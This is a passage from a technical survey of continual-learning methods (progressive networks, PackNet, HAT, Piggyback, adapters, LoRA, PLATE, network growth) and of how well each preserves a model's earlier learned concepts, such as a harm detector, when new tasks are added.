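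To find out which old features the new columns relied on, Rusu and colleagues estimated how much the final policy would change if the activations in each layer of each column changed slightly. They checked these estimates by measuring how much noise, added to one layer at a time, halved the score, and the results were similar. For Pong flipped left to right, the new column reused both of the old column's visual layers but largely relearned the layer that links vision to action, because the paddle and ball had moved. For a zoomed version, the new column reused only the first visual layer. The original Pong network depended almost entirely on one of the eight feature maps in that layer, and the new columns relied on the same one.

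Across 72 three-column networks trained on Atari games, earlier learning helped most when the new column combined old visual features with new ones, and hurt most when the new column relied entirely on old ones. How much a new column uses an old feature therefore depends on training and varies by task, and the proof about column 1 does not constrain it.

### Packing several tasks into one network

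*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) isolates tasks without enlarging the network. Large networks can usually lose many weights with little effect on accuracy. After training on the first task, PackNet prunes the network by setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero. It then briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy and freezes them. Training on the second task changes only the pruned weights, although the second task also uses the frozen ones. PackNet then prunes and freezes again.

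PackNet soon runs low on free weights. If it frees half of a layer's 1,024 weights after the first task and three quarters of the newly trained ones after each later task, the second task has 512 weights to train, the third has 384, and the fourth has 288.

| Task | Weights it can train | Weights it keeps | Weights left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 512 | 128 | 384 |
| 3 | 384 | 96 | 288 |
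| 4 | 288 | 72 | 216 |
| 5 | 216 | 54 | 162 |

By the tenth task, only 51 weights are available and the task can keep 13. Mallya and Lazebnik used the same proportions on an image classifier with 134 million weights. It had 67 million free after the first task, about 50 million after the second and about 37 million after the third. Its error rate in telling car models apart was 16.0% when they added that task first, 18.3% when they added it second and 19.9% when they added it third.

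PackNet guarantees exact preservation only after the first round of pruning, because pruning itself changes the old network. Removing half the weights raised the network's error on its original task, classifying ImageNet photographs, from 28.4% to 29.3%. A designer who had checked a goal concept in the original network would have to check it again after pruning. The error then stayed at 29.3% as the network learned new tasks. With a method that trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs, the error rose to 39.2% after three more tasks.

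Besides weights, many networks store running averages of the training data, which batch normalisation uses to rescale activations. New data would shift these averages, so Mallya and Lazebnik froze them as well.

To perform an old task again, PackNet has to set all the later weights to zero, using a stored mask that records which weights belong to which task. A unit that computed x₁ for the old task might compute x₁ + 5x₂ for the new one, so the old outputs return only when the mask removes the 5x₂ term. As a result, PackNet cannot perform an old and a new task in the same pass. Mallya and Lazebnik also tried pruning whole units, which allows this, but they could remove only about 4,000 of 12,416 units without substantial damage, which left room for just one more task.

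### Learned masks

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, trained the masks along with the weights. In their method, HAT, each task multiplies the output of each unit by a number a between 0 and 1, computed as

a = σ(s·e),

where e is trainable, σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and s controls how steep the step is. While the network learns a later task, HAT multiplies the gradient for the weight between units i and j by

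1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ),

using the largest values of a that any earlier task gave those two units. If both are 1, the weight cannot change. If one of them is 0, the weight can change, but this does no harm to the old tasks, because their masks silence that unit. In practice the values only come close to 0 and 1. If both units have a = 0.99, then 1% of the gradient still gets through, so the protection is nearly exact but not provably so.

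Serrà and colleagues compared methods on eight image datasets, giving each method 7.1 million weights in total. Their "forgetting ratio" is 0 for a method as accurate as a network trained on all the tasks together and −1 for a method no better than guessing. HAT scored −0.06, a progressive network −0.11 and elastic weight consolidation −0.25. The progressive network scored below 0 even though it forgot nothing, because each column had too few weights to learn its task well.

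HAT also eventually runs out of free capacity. When capacity becomes scarce, *AdaHAT* (Wang, Bo and colleagues, 2026) lets frozen weights change a little, which improves average accuracy over long sequences of tasks but causes some forgetting. It protects each weight according to how many earlier tasks use it. This could be a poor rule for goal concepts, since a harm detector that only one earlier task used would be among the first things to change.

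A third approach, *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018), leaves the weights of a trained network unchanged and learns only a mask of zeros and ones over them for each new task. A unit with weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1) can become (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0) for one task and (0.1, 0, 0, 1) for another. Each mask needs one bit per weight, about 3% of the size of a network with 32-bit weights, and there is no limit on the number of tasks. The ImageNet error stayed at 28.42%, because removing the mask restores the original network.

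Switching weights off can work as well as fine-tuning them. In classifying car models, Piggyback had an error of 11.9%, compared with 12.5% for a separate, fully fine-tuned network. It did less well in deeper networks on images unlike the photographs used to train the original network. In identifying painters with a 50-layer network, its error was 28.7%, compared with 24.4% for full fine-tuning. Its accuracy also depends heavily on what the original network learned. In classifying bird species, its error was 18% when the original network was trained on ImageNet and 66% when its weights were random.

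### What isolation costs

Progressive networks grow quickly as they add columns. If all the columns have the same width and every lateral connection is a full matrix, each layer above the first needs 55 times as many weights with ten columns as with one, while ten separate networks would need ten times as many. Rusu and colleagues found that new columns used a shrinking fraction of this capacity, which suggested that most of it was unnecessary.

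*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) reduces parameter growth by replacing each lateral matrix with a product of two thin ones. It also adds a trainable gate between 0 and 1 to each lateral connection, which can shut out unhelpful columns. On twelve simulated robot tasks, the resulting network succeeded 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 90.3% for separate networks and 77.4% for an ordinary progressive network. The ordinary network failed completely at two tasks that the separate networks usually managed, so unrestricted access to old features can make new learning worse.

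A harder problem is choosing the column or mask for each input, because an input does not always reveal which task it belongs to. Serrà and colleagues give the example of a network that first learns to tell birds from dogs and then, using the same pictures, learns to tell brown animals from black ones. The picture alone does not show which distinction the network should make.

A model can infer an input's task in several ways. Mochi Lab's *Architecture-Based Methods* describes one system that tries every mask and keeps the one with the most confident prediction, and another that trains a gate to recognise which task's data an input resembles. It warns that such methods may fail on ambiguous inputs. *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) combines HAT's masks with classifiers that also learn to detect inputs from outside their task.

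Kushawaha and colleagues use a frozen language model to match each instruction to a short description of what each column can do. When they withheld the column for opening drawers, the language model tried the ones for opening doors and for reaching. Both failed, and the system trained a new column. Robotics suits this method because a drawer that stays shut shows that the choice of column was wrong. If a selector sends a harmful request to a column trained for programming, and that column answers it fluently, there may be nothing to show that the choice was wrong.

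Column 1's output never changes, but the whole system's output is guaranteed to stay exactly the same only on inputs for which the selector chooses column 1.

Isolation also prevents backward transfer, in which new learning improves old skills. Mochi Lab points out that this results from the same freezing that prevents forgetting. Full fine-tuning on arithmetic made Llama-7B better at tracking which object was in which box, but a frozen column could not improve this way. If column 1 learned to recognise diamonds by how they scatter light and column 2 then learned chemistry, column 1 would still classify imitations that scatter light the same way as diamonds. Piggyback is even more restrictive, because learning one added task cannot help with another either.

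### Isolation in language models

*The Self-Learning Agent with a Progressive Neural Network Integrated Transformer* (2025) applies the progressive design directly to a language model. It uses LLaMA 3.2 as a frozen first column for conversation and adds a second column for programming, with lateral connections from the first. The argument from the layer equation applies too, as long as the first column keeps its own output layer and nothing feeds back into that column.

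Other methods keep only part of the guarantee. Bochkov (2025), in *Growing Transformers*, trained a small language model three layers at a time, freezing each group before adding the next on top. In this strict version, the old layers' activations stay exactly the same. The model's outputs still change because the new layers process those activations further and the final output layer continues to train. Running only the old layers with a saved copy of the earlier output layer would recover the old outputs.

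The restriction also reduced quality. The nine-layer model ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 4.12, compared with 3.71 for one trained all at once. In a longer run with sixteen layers, Bochkov added phases of low-rank updates to every layer, because frozen early representations make a model increasingly rigid. He then merged the updates into the old weights, so this version preserves neither the weights nor the activations.

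In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) froze the 1% of weights that seemed most important to what a model had already learned. As LLaMA-3-8B learned mathematics, programming, logic and conversation in turn, its scores on earlier tasks fell by 5.1% on average, compared with 9.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Reselecting the 1% every 500 steps reduced the drop to 4.7%. Freezing 2% or more lowered the model's overall scores. The method is useful, but it leaves 99% of the weights free to change, so the activations on old inputs will also change.

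The set of important weights also changed during training. The overlap between the first and last sets, as a share of all the weights in either set, fell to 44.7%. Since the sets were the same size, about 38% of the weights protected at the start were no longer protected at the end. A designer could not rely on such a method to keep protecting the weights behind a particular goal concept.

Two further methods divide capacity by the kind of input, giving up strict isolation to use that capacity better. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts instructions into six types of thinking and directs each update to the weights that matter most for its type, so later updates of the same type can presumably still interfere with earlier ones. It also warns that training few weights does not by itself protect earlier learning. In *Is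 Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) work with prompts, here meaning small sets of trainable numbers that steer a frozen model. They argue that giving each task its own prompts wastes capacity, so they let tasks share prompts and limit changes to the ones used most.

### When a new column ignores an old concept

In a progressive network, column 1 keeps its weights, so its activations and the output of any fixed readout of them stay the same on every input. An old concept keeps its role in whatever column 1 does, but its role in what column 2 does depends on the lateral connections.

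Suppose column 1 computes a harm feature h and refuses any request for which h is greater than 1. Column 2 handles programming. It has a feature z of its own, which detects requests in programming languages it does not know, and it refuses if

r = u·h + v·z

is greater than 1, where u is the weight of the lateral connection. A request for harmful code in a familiar language has h = 2 and z = 0. If u is 1, then r is 2 and column 2 refuses. If u is 0, then r is 0 and column 2 writes the code. Column 1's harm feature is still 2, a probe on it still gives the verdict "harmful", and column 1 would still refuse if the selector had chosen it.

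Ordinary training can easily produce a zero weight. The gradient of the loss with respect to u is the gradient with respect to r multiplied by h. If the programming examples contain no harmful requests, h is zero on all of them, so the gradient for u is also zero and column 2 doesn't learn to use the harm feature. If u starts at zero, it stays there. Otherwise, weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at every step, gradually brings it toward zero. Kushawaha and colleagues apply weight decay to their lateral connections.

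They also measured how much of each new column's signal came from older columns. For a robot arm learning to pick up a can, the share from columns trained in a different simulator fell from 42% with 10 demonstrations to 25% with 50. For the other pick-up tasks, it fell from roughly a quarter to at most 3%, as new columns drew more on closely related skills. A designer could treat a drop in this share as a warning sign, but a high share would not show that a new column uses the harm feature, because the share covers everything that comes from an older column.

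Masks allow the same failure, because a Piggyback mask for a new task can switch off the weights that compute the concept of harm. In one network, the masks for identifying painters switched off about a third of all weights.

One remedy would be to make the system refuse whenever column 1 would refuse. This veto would add little computation in a progressive network, because column 1 already runs to supply the lateral connections. PackNet would need a second pass with the old mask. The veto would restore the harm feature's influence over programming requests, but it would also carry over column 1's mistakes, including any on kinds of request that did not exist when its designers checked it.

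## Adapters and low-rank updates

Like progressive networks, adapters and low-rank updates keep the old weights frozen, but they place small trainable parts inside the frozen network instead of beside it. They add far fewer parameters than a new column would. However, later layers of the old network receive altered activations, so the proof that column 1 never changes does not apply.

### The bottleneck adapter

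Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, designed an adapter for language models that works in four steps.

1. Take a layer's activations h, a list of d numbers, and multiply them by a matrix D to get a much shorter list of m numbers.
2. Apply a simple nonlinear function σ to each of the m numbers.
3. Multiply the result by a matrix U to get back to d numbers.
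4. Add these to the original activations.

The adapter therefore computes

h′ = h + U σ(D h).

The adapter has 2md + d + m weights, including its two sets of constants (biases). If d is 1,000 and m is 50, that is 101,050 weights, about a tenth as many as in a full 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. D and U start close to zero, so at first h′ is almost equal to h and the network behaves almost exactly as it did without the adapter.

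On nine language tasks, adapters averaged 80.0 points and full fine-tuning averaged 80.4. Full fine-tuning needed a complete copy of the model for every task, while all the adapters together enlarged the model by only 30%. Houlsby and colleagues write that a model with adapters has "perfect memory of previous tasks", which is true only because each task has its own adapter and someone loads the right one. Each task also has its own trained values for the numbers that rescale activations in each layer, so switching tasks means switching those too.

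### Low-rank updates

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which has become the most common way to fine-tune a language model cheaply. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

h = W x + (α/r) B A x.

Here x is the layer's input, A turns it into r numbers, B turns those r numbers into a full-sized output, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, A and B have 131,072 weights between them, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

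A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the product BA is zero. Before training, the adapted model therefore gives the same output as the base model on every input.

Unlike a bottleneck adapter, LoRA has no nonlinear function between its two matrices. After training, an engineer can merge the update into the network by adding (α/r)BA to W and storing the sum as a single matrix of the original size. Full fine-tuning could have reached the same matrix, so LoRA is better understood as restricted fine-tuning than as an enlargement of the network. *Neutral Residues* (Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou, 2025) likewise argues that LoRA adds no capacity, whereas bottleneck adapters do.

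### Why the guarantee ends with the first step

Write s for α/r, and let δ be the gradient of the new loss with respect to the layer's output on a new input x. Since B is zero, the first gradient for A is zero too, so A stays where it is. The gradient for B is s δ(Ax)ᵀ. After one step of size η, the layer's output on an old input x₀ has changed by

−η s² δ (Ax · Ax₀).

The correction applies to old inputs as well as new ones, because the formula for h does not restrict it to the new task. For random A, the dot product Ax · Ax₀ is on average proportional to x · x₀, so the damage depends on how much the old and new inputs overlap, as it did in full fine-tuning.

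The first LoRA step can change outputs that a full fine-tuning step would leave alone. If x and x₀ are perpendicular, a full step on x does not affect the output on x₀. But A maps each input to r numbers, and two perpendicular inputs usually overlap a little after this mapping. The typical overlap is 1/√r of what it would be for two identical inputs, or a quarter for rank 16.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can affect a concept. Suppose W is the identity matrix, so the layer returns its input unchanged, and a readout uses the first coordinate of the output as a score, labeling the input "harmful" if the score is above 0.5. The old input (1, 0) scores 1. A new input, (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.6, but the new task requires its score to be below zero.

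A rank-one update adds b aᵀ to W, where a and b are vectors, so the output becomes x + b(a · x). If b = (−1, 0) and a = (0.6, 0.8), then a · x is 1 for the new input and the score falls to −0.4, as required. For the old input, a · x is 0.6, so the score falls from 1 to 0.4 and the verdict flips to "harmless", even though no entry of W has changed.

If b stays the same and a = (0, 1), the new input scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which also satisfies the new task. The old input still scores 1 because a · x is zero. Only this second update preserves the old verdict, but ordinary training on the new task moves a towards the harmful first update, because the gradient for a points along the new input (0.6, 0.8).

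### How a change spreads through frozen layers

A change in one layer reaches all the later ones. Suppose a layer with weights W used to receive the activations h. After an update, its weights are W + ΔW and it receives h + Δh. Its output changes by

(W + ΔW)(h + Δh) − W h = ΔW h + (W + ΔW) Δh.

The first term is the effect of the weight change on the old activations. The second is the effect of the change in activations passing through the new weights. A frozen layer with no adapter has ΔW = 0, but its output still changes by W Δh.

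In the two-dimensional example, take a = (0.6, 0.8) again but let b = (0, −1). The old input now produces (1, −0.6). The first coordinate is 1, as before, so the readout still classifies the input as "harmful". But if a frozen unit in the next layer adds the two coordinates, its output falls from 1 to 0.4.

The same equation shows when old outputs stay exactly the same. In *PLATE*, Cosentino (2026) proves that this happens if ΔW h = 0 at every layer for every old input. The first layer receives the input itself, so Δh is zero there. If ΔW h is also zero, the layer's output stays the same, so Δh is zero at the next layer, and so on through the last layer. Such an update is strictly conservative on the old inputs, as in the example with a = (0, 1).

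The condition is very hard to meet in a large model. A linear update that gives zero for two activation patterns also gives zero for every weighted sum of them. If the old activations at some layer span all d dimensions, only the zero update meets the condition. The activations of a base model trained on much of the internet probably come close to spanning them, so designers must either accept approximate protection or use a nonlinear module.

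### How much LoRA forgets

Early evidence suggested that LoRA reduces forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the LoRA model (rank 256) scored 0.617 on these tests and the fully fine-tuned model 0.545. But the LoRA model had also learned less, solving 22.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 26.3% for the fully fine-tuned model.

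A method that changes the model less will forget less, so the fairer comparison is between models that have learned equally well. When Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming questions and answers instead of raw code, LoRA with a rank of 256 matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less. On mathematical questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. LoRA models with higher ranks learned more and forgot more.

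*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares how the two methods change a model's weights. Any matrix is a sum of terms σ u vᵀ, where u and v are called singular vectors. Each term responds to input along v and produces output along u with strength σ. In LoRA-tuned models, some of the strongest singular vectors, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, had low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the base matrix. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them among the ten strongest directions, and mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions.

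There is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting. In a version of LLaMA2-7B tuned on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. When they instead weakened original directions of similar strength, forgetting increased. In a smaller model, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 across training runs, though in LLaMA2-7B it was only 0.59.

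Intruders also accumulate over successive tasks. The researchers trained the smaller model on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. In this setting, LoRA forgot faster than full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks forgot fastest. The researchers retrained the classifier for each task before every test, so an outdated classifier does not fully explain the loss. The finding that LoRA forgets less therefore applies to a single round of training with sensible settings, and it can reverse over a series of merged updates or when the learning rate is high.

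Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) object in *VeFA* that cosine similarity is a poor measure of forgetting, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the singular vectors without changing what the network computes. This criticism is fair, but it does not explain why weakening the intruders restored old abilities. Their method avoids intruders by only rescaling each of a layer's inputs, so the new weights cannot produce outputs outside the space that the old weights could reach.

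An update can avoid intruder dimensions and still not be conservative. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the first input by 0.4 introduces no new direction, because the layer still treats the two coordinates separately. But the old input's score falls from 1 to 0.4, and the verdict flips as it did before.

### How strong an update can be

If an update is weak enough, no intruder appears. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for the point at which one does. From the singular values of the base matrix they calculate a critical strength θ. If σ₁ is the largest singular value of BA, an intruder should appear once someone multiplies the finished update by

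s* = θ / ((α/r) σ₁).

For example, if θ is 6 and the update's strongest direction has strength 4, then s* is 1.5. The layer should be free of intruders unless someone strengthens the update by half. If s* is below 1, the update has already crossed the threshold.

Over 18 adapters, the formula came within a factor of two of the true threshold on 82% of layers. Guessing the same typical value for every layer of an adapter did just as well, but finding that value requires testing the trained adapter, and a single value cannot show which layers are at risk. The formula was fairly good at telling which layers had intruders. It ranked a random layer with intruders above a random layer without them 89% of the time.

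At rank 256 and with the same training recipe, 91% of the layers in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with none in OLMo-2-7B. Damage could also rise steeply with strength. A Llama model tuned on mathematics had a perplexity on ordinary text of 6.3 at half strength, 7.2 at full strength, 13.7 at double and 15,562 at four times full strength. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) found signs of a similarly abrupt transition in a simplified mathematical model of attention, depending on the size of the update and the number of layers.

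The threshold also helps explain why full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning in two models spread the changes over roughly 350 to 400 directions, so even the strongest was 100 to 200 times below the threshold. LoRA concentrates a comparable amount of change in at most r directions.

A designer can act on this fairly easily. Limiting the strength of each layer's update in the Mistral model reduced the increase in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77, with no loss on the new task. Halving the learning rate instead reduced it to 1.12, so the formula is mainly useful for predicting which models need such care. It measures damage to general text prediction, and a particular goal concept might fail well before that damage becomes visible, as the concept in the two-dimensional example did after one modest update.

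### When old features have specialised

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) studies a network simple enough to analyse exactly. A fixed "teacher" network supplies the right answers for the first task, and a "student" network with one hidden layer learns to reproduce them. The student's hidden weights and its readout for the first task are then frozen, and it learns a second task from a second teacher through a LoRA update and a new readout. Because the old readout never changes, any forgetting comes from changes in the representation, which makes the set-up a direct test of readout preservation.

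The result depends on how well the student had learned the first task. Early in training, its hidden units all respond to a mixture of the teacher's features. Later they specialise, each matching one feature. If the switch to the second task came before specialisation, LoRA preserved much more of the first task than full fine-tuning did. If it came afterwards, LoRA reused the specialised units for the new task and forgot as much as full fine-tuning.

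This would be a problem for goal concepts if it carried over to large models. A designer would want a concept such as harm to be well learned and clearly represented before relying on it, which sounds more like the specialised case. However, Marchetta and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training before specialisation is complete, and they warn against applying their exact predictions to deep networks.

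Raising the rank of the update improved learning of the second task only until the rank reached the number of features that task required, five in their example, while forgetting of the first task kept growing. This agrees with what Biderman and colleagues found in a language model, but in the series of six merged updates, forgetting was worst at the lowest ranks. This is possibly because a low-rank update has to put more strength into each direction to learn the same task, which makes intruders more likely. A low rank therefore does not reliably protect against forgetting.

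The researchers ranked the hidden units by the size of their weights in the first task's readout, froze the most important ones and let LoRA change only the rest. This greatly reduced forgetting, even in the specialised case, and hardly affected learning of the second task. Protecting random units, or the least important ones, worked much less well. Freezing the important units also reduced forgetting in an 18-layer image classifier. Without freezing, the share of the LoRA update that fell on those units was no lower than chance at any rank.

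A designer with a readout for a goal concept could rank units in the same way. But masking one layer does not stop altered activations from reaching it from earlier layers, as the equation for layer change shows.

A softer approach is to penalise changes in sensitive directions, as elastic weight consolidation does. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies such a penalty to the LoRA weights and recovers about 4 percentage points of lost performance on old tasks. The penalty works better when the data used to estimate sensitivity cover more of the old abilities, so a concept missing from those data may get little protection.

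### Modules that output almost nothing on old data

The methods described so far limit the size or location of an update. Signe Talla and colleagues instead train new modules to output values close to zero on old inputs, which turns the requirement that s(x) be zero on D into a training objective.

The modules sit beside the existing layers and add about 20% to the model's weights. Each has a gate, a single number that multiplies the module's whole output. The gate replaces negative values with zero, so it can switch the module off completely. This nonlinearity lets a module leave old activations unchanged even when no nonzero linear update could. For example, the old activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) span the plane, so any nonzero linear update changes at least one of them. But a module with the gate max(0, −x₁) is off for both and active for (−1, 0).

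During training, the researchers mix in some data similar to the old data and penalise the average size of the modules' outputs on it. The modules' output matrices start at zero, as in LoRA, and the other new weights start unusually small.

They tested this by teaching French to a billion-weight model that had learned only English. The old-style data came from Wikipedia, while the test of forgetting used medical research papers, so the model could not pass just by preserving its behaviour on the training text. The table shows prediction error, where lower is better.

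| Method | English, with 10% English data | French, with 10% English data | English, with no English data | French, with no English data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.663 | 1.175 | 0.663 | 1.175 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.874 | 0.755 |
| LoRA | 0.730 | 0.818 | 0.770 | 0.814 |
| Ordinary adapters | 0.687 | 0.812 | 0.720 | 0.810 |
| Neutral residues | 0.668 | 0.793 | 0.684 | 0.790 |

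With some English data, the new method raised the English error by 0.005, compared with 0.067 for LoRA, and it learned French better than LoRA did. Full fine-tuning learned French best but raised the English error most. Lowering its learning rate reduced its English error to 0.705 but raised its French error to 0.840.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the gate. In a separate comparison, adding the gate reduced the English error from 0.686 to 0.673. Adding the penalty as well gave an error of 0.674, though English test scores rose slightly. The penalty without the gate did not help.

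The outputs are only close to zero, and the remaining differences can be uneven. When Signe Talla and colleagues taught Slovak to Gemma-2B, its average score on five English tests fell from 53.2 to 51.5, but its score on one of them, a school science test, fell from 47.0 to 42.8. A designer who cares about one concept would have to test that concept, since the average could stay high even if the concept were lost.

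It is also unclear what should count as old. The gates here learn to separate English from other languages, so a harmful request in French counts as a new input. The modules can therefore change how the model represents that request, even if the model already had a concept of harm in English.

### Directions that the old weights barely use

Neutral residues work best with data that resemble the old data, which a developer may not have. PLATE needs none. It restricts each update to the form

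ΔW = B A Qᵀ,

where training changes only A, which starts at zero. B selects which of the layer's output units may change, and Q selects which input directions the update may respond to. Cosentino computes both from the base model's weights.

Q is based on the idea that trained weights contain information about their training data. If many units in a layer respond to a direction, old inputs probably have a component in that direction. PLATE therefore restricts updates to directions that the frozen units respond to only weakly, as a substitute for the exact condition ΔW h = 0. B selects units that closely resemble other units, on the assumption that the network can do without them.

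An approximation of this kind cannot rule out forgetting. Let ε be the largest change, to first order, that any allowed update of size 1 makes to the old outputs. Cosentino proves that, under certain assumptions about the old loss, some allowed update of small size ρ raises that loss by at least about cρ²ε², where c is a positive constant. Halving ε reduces this bound to a quarter, but the bound is zero only when ε is zero. Training may not find the worst update, so the theorem does not predict how much a model will forget.

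In experiments, PLATE preserved earlier abilities better than LoRA. After training on mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B gained about 13 points on mathematics with either method, but its score on a test of following instructions fell by about 16 points with LoRA and hardly at all with PLATE. In a small network that learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, accuracy on the first five digits fell by about 26% with full fine-tuning, 7% to 9% with LoRA and 1.85% with PLATE. PLATE's protection sometimes hindered new learning. When another model was trained to follow instructions with few trainable weights, it learned better with LoRA than with PLATE.

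Cosentino also tested which part of the design prevented forgetting. Replacing *Q* with random directions increased forgetting in the digit network from 0.2% to between 1.5% and 2.4%, while replacing *B* with a random choice of units barely changed it. This agrees with the two-dimensional example, in which the choice of *a* determined whether the old input was safe.

However, the weights can be misleading. Suppose PLATE had to change the first output in the two-dimensional example. It would use the other unit's weights, (0, 1), and treat the direction (1, 0) as free to use, even though the old input lies in that direction. This extreme failure is unlikely in large layers, which contain many similar units, and the random-direction test suggests that the directions PLATE selects are usually good ones. A concept that matters only on rare inputs, and to which few units respond, would be most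 at risk.

### Removing an adapter

An engineer can recover the base model exactly by switching off its adapters, however they were trained. If A and B are stored separately from W, switching them off makes the layer compute W x again, so the model gives the base model's output on every input, including untested ones. For bottleneck adapters, the engineer must also restore the original rescaling values and output layer.

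Once the update is merged, the original model can be restored only if someone has kept the base weights or can reconstruct them. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA from the merged matrix recovers W. This holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change the result. For example, in a format that keeps three significant digits, a weight of 0.0123 plus an update of 1.00 becomes 1.01, and subtracting 1.00 gives 0.01. The difference may be too small to matter, but the recovered model is no longer guaranteed to be the one the designers checked.

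Full fine-tuning is also reversible if you keep a copy of the base model, but adapters take much less storage. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned versions would take up about 35 terabytes, compared with about 354 gigabytes for the base model and 100 LoRA updates. Shuttleworth and colleagues also recommend keeping adapters separate, because merging a series of them accumulates intruder dimensions.

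Removing an adapter restores the old concept but also removes the new skill. An engineer could switch the adapter on only for inputs that need it, but would then need a way to identify those inputs, as with a progressive network. If a second adapter was trained while the first was switched on, removing only the first changes the activations that reach the second, which may then no longer work properly. Removing both still recovers the base model.

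## Growing a network without changing its function at the start

Developers can also enlarge a network by adding units to its layers or adding whole layers. If they choose the starting values of the new weights carefully, the enlarged network at first computes exactly what the old one did, which researchers call function-preserving growth. It is then a conservative extension in the strictest sense, because its outputs match the old network's on every input, but this is guaranteed only until training begins.

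### Three constructions

In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) developed function-preserving growth to save time when training large image classifiers. They initialized a large network from a smaller trained one instead of from random weights. The large network went on learning the same task, so they were not concerned with forgetting, and they considered it safe to train all its weights.

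Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block computes a result B(x) from its input x and outputs x + B(x). Adding a new block doesn't change the network's function as long as the new block's B(x) is zero. There are two simple ways to arrange this.

One is to put the block behind a gate, a single trainable number α that starts at zero. The block then computes

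x + α B(x),

which equals x whatever the weights inside B are. The gradient for those weights contains the factor α, so at first only the gate can learn. Once the gate has moved away from zero, the rest of the block starts to learn too. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) applies a similar idea to every dimension of a transformer and points out that most earlier methods preserve a transformer's function only approximately.

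The other way is to set the block's output weights to zero. *LLaMA Pro* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2024) did this with copies of a language model's existing blocks. As in LoRA, the output weights receive a gradient immediately, and the weights before them receive one only after the output weights have moved away from zero. An earlier method zeroed the weights that rescale a block's input, which also keeps the new block from changing the model's output at the start. But Wu and colleagues showed that in LLaMA models the gradient for these weights can then be zero as well, so training would never change them.

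The third construction widens an existing layer by duplicating its units and scaling down their outgoing weights. Each transformer block contains a part called an MLP, which computes σ(XW₁)W₂, where X is its input and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately. To double its width, one puts two copies of W₁ side by side and stacks two copies of ½W₂ on top of each other. If Y stands for σ(XW₁), then

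σ(X [W₁ W₁]) = [Y Y], and

[Y Y] [½W₂ ; ½W₂] = ½YW₂ + ½YW₂ = YW₂,

which is the original output. With k copies, each set of outgoing weights is divided by k.

If training can change both copies, however, they receive identical gradients and remain identical, so the larger network cannot compute anything new. Chen and colleagues therefore recommended adding a little noise, which means the original function is preserved only approximately. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) duplicated parts of a large model and found that adding noise with a hundredth of the spread of the original weights raised accuracy by about 1%.

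Exact preservation also does not show how well the enlarged network will learn. In *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, Unlu (2026) doubled the width of a small language model in several ways. The version whose new units were exact copies of existing ones learned best over 16 training steps. Over 128 steps with a fixed data order and no random dropping of units, a version whose new units started dormant did better than the exact copies, although both preserved the original function equally well.

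### Training the new half of a doubled layer

In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) used duplication to teach new tasks to Gemma3-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Doubling the MLP in every block increased the number of weights by about 60%. In their main method, G-Freeze, they trained only the new copies and froze everything else. This also lets the two copies become different, since only one of them can change.

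They compared this with full fine-tuning on English-to-French translation, entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), science questions and mathematics. For each task, they trained all the models for the same number of steps, enough for full fine-tuning to converge. They measured forgetting with WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model chooses between two ways of completing a sentence.

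G-Freeze matched full fine-tuning on the new tasks other than mathematics, and WinoGrande accuracy hardly moved, staying within about 2% as the researchers varied the number of enlarged layers from 1 to 20. The same pattern held in a model four times as large. But full fine-tuning on translation or entailment reduced WinoGrande accuracy almost to zero. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, and the drop overstates how much common sense it had lost.

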